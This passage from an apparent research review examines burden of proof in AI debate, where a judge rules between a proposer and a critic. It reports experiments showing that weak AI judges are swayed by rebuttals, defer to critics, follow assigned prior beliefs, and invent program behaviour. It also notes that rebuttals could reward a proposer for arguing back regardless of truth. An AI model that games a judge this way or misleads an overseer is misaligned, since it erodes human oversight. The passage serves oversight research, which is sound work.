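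Rebuttals had no clear effect on accuracy, but they made the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more likely to accept the proposer's answer. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. Its error rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

In training, that would reward the proposer for arguing back whether or not it was right. Elasky and colleagues tested only verdicts on untrained debaters and leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training. Arcadia Alignment and Kenton and colleagues, who put debaters under pressure to win, both found settings in which a rebuttal made verdicts more accurate.

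Rebuttals may also matter little because some judges follow the critic. In the June post, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop arises because a good critic makes most of its mistakes on hard questions. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge mostly defers to the critic, despite instructions to check the solution itself. If they are right, the proposer mainly has to persuade the critic.

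### When the judge already has a view

A judge's beliefs before the debate can also impose a burden. Suppose the judge initially gives the honest debater's answer a probability *p*. To raise that to 50%, the honest debater needs evidence that is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to appear if the answer is right as if it is wrong. If *p* is 50%, any evidence in the honest debater's favour is enough. If *p* is 10%, the evidence must be nine times as likely, and the opponent needs none. The judge is told to pick the likelier answer in both cases, and may not notice applying a stricter standard to one side.

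It is sometimes fair for a judge to require more evidence from the side that contradicts what the judge already believes. A judge who knows that most bridge decks are sound should want good evidence from someone who says that a particular deck isn't. This becomes a problem when the judge's belief is false, because debate is partly meant to correct such beliefs. The New York University experiment avoided the issue by using fiction that the judges hadn't read. In 91% of the sessions, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

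*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tests judges who already have a view, in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI models. The researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked about a detail that the first answer bears on, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the second question in three rounds of at most 100 words per speech, and the person then answered that question again.

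Among the 92 people who took the standard version, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. A comparison group of 80 heard a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers repeated the debates with AI judges, using a system prompt to give each judge a true or false general belief. The table compares human judges with Claude Sonnet 4, the model they tested most. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

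| Judge before the debate | People who changed their answer | Claude Sonnet 4 verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the detail, true general belief | 6 of 18 (33%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Wrong on the detail, false general belief | 13 of 36 (36%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
| Right on the detail, true general belief | 2 of 29 (7%) | 8 of 181 (4%) |
| Right on the detail, false general belief | 2 of 9 (22%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |

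People with a false general belief were more likely to start with the wrong answer, but those who did changed their minds about as often as people with a true belief who also started wrong. The groups are small, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Even after the debate, only 44% of the people with a false general belief had the right answer.

When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, the outcome depended almost entirely on its assigned general belief. The honest debater persuaded 71% of the judges who started with the wrong answer when the general belief supported its side, and 8% when it didn't. Judges who started with the right answer despite a false general belief almost always gave it up after hearing both sides. The debate seems to have given these judges arguments for the general belief they already held, rather than a reason to reconsider it.

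GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern as Claude Sonnet 4. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose, but only from 4% to 20%. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. All of these models are well behind the best current ones, though a debate judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters.

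A panel of judges can create a burden of its own. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that discussed the debate afterwards, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who had a wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. So the identical judges put a heavier burden on a correct minority than on a mistaken one, and the mixed panels did the reverse. Because the mixed panels varied both model and persona, the experiment can't show which helped.

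Across the standard debates and group sessions in the study, 61% of the verdicts that people gave straight after the debate were right. A stricter standard of proof that counted only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 would raise accuracy to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts would remain.

### A standard of proof in the judge's instructions

The burdens so far came from the judge's habits or beliefs, but Elasky and colleagues also wrote one into their prompt for programming problems, under the label "standard-of-proof". The judge could rule a solution incorrect only with a specific input on which the program fails and a step-by-step trace of the wrong output, but could rule it correct after checking one non-trivial example. The prompt also told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Together these rules put the burden on whoever says there is a mistake, although Elasky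 and colleagues don't describe them that way. Kenton and colleagues gave their judge nearly the opposite rule for mathematics, under which Alice's solution fails if she cites an advanced result without proof.

The judge did not always apply the standard, even when it was clear. In one problem, the critic named a failing input, zero, but misreported what the program would print. In its table of test cases, the gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly described the program as having a special line for zero. The judge ruled the program correct with 99% confidence, so the critic lost despite producing almost exactly the evidence the instructions demanded.

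In another problem, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that the program worked. The judge, this time a Qwen model, decided that the program overwrote the last item of a list, and missed the code's check for that case. It then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong. A standard of proof protects the proposer only if someone other than the judge has to meet it, and here the judge both supplied the evidence against the program and ruled on it.

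Elasky and colleagues suspected that the instructions were encouraging such inventions, so they removed four clauses and reran the judge on the stored transcripts. The clauses were the standard of proof, the advice to lean towards "correct", a warning that proposers defend their own work, and an instruction to trace an example. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, macro-F1 rose by more than 0.08 when only the proposer had spoken and hardly changed in the two formats with a critic. With the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, little changed. With gpt-oss-20B, macro-F1 fell by between 0.02 and 0.07 in all four formats, partly because the shorter prompt led this judge to return more verdicts in an unreadable format.

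This comes close to testing a burden of proof, but it doesn't isolate one. Two of the four clauses favour the proposer, one favours the critic, and the last is about how to work, so any of them could cause a change in the verdicts. The October study has a similar problem. Its prompt told each AI judge to answer from its assigned belief, but to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. This instruction also sets a burden of proof, and the researchers acknowledge that some judges may have been following it rather than weighing the arguments.

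A cleaner test would reuse the method and change only one sentence of the judge's prompt, keeping the transcripts fixed. In one run, the researcher would tell the judge that a claim neither side has settled counts for the proposer, and in another, that it counts against the proposer. The number of verdicts that change would show how much the rule matters, and checking them against the answer key would show whether the changes made the verdicts more accurate. The test would not cost much, since by the May paper's accounting, having Qwen3.5-35B judge 988 stored programming answers cost about $16.
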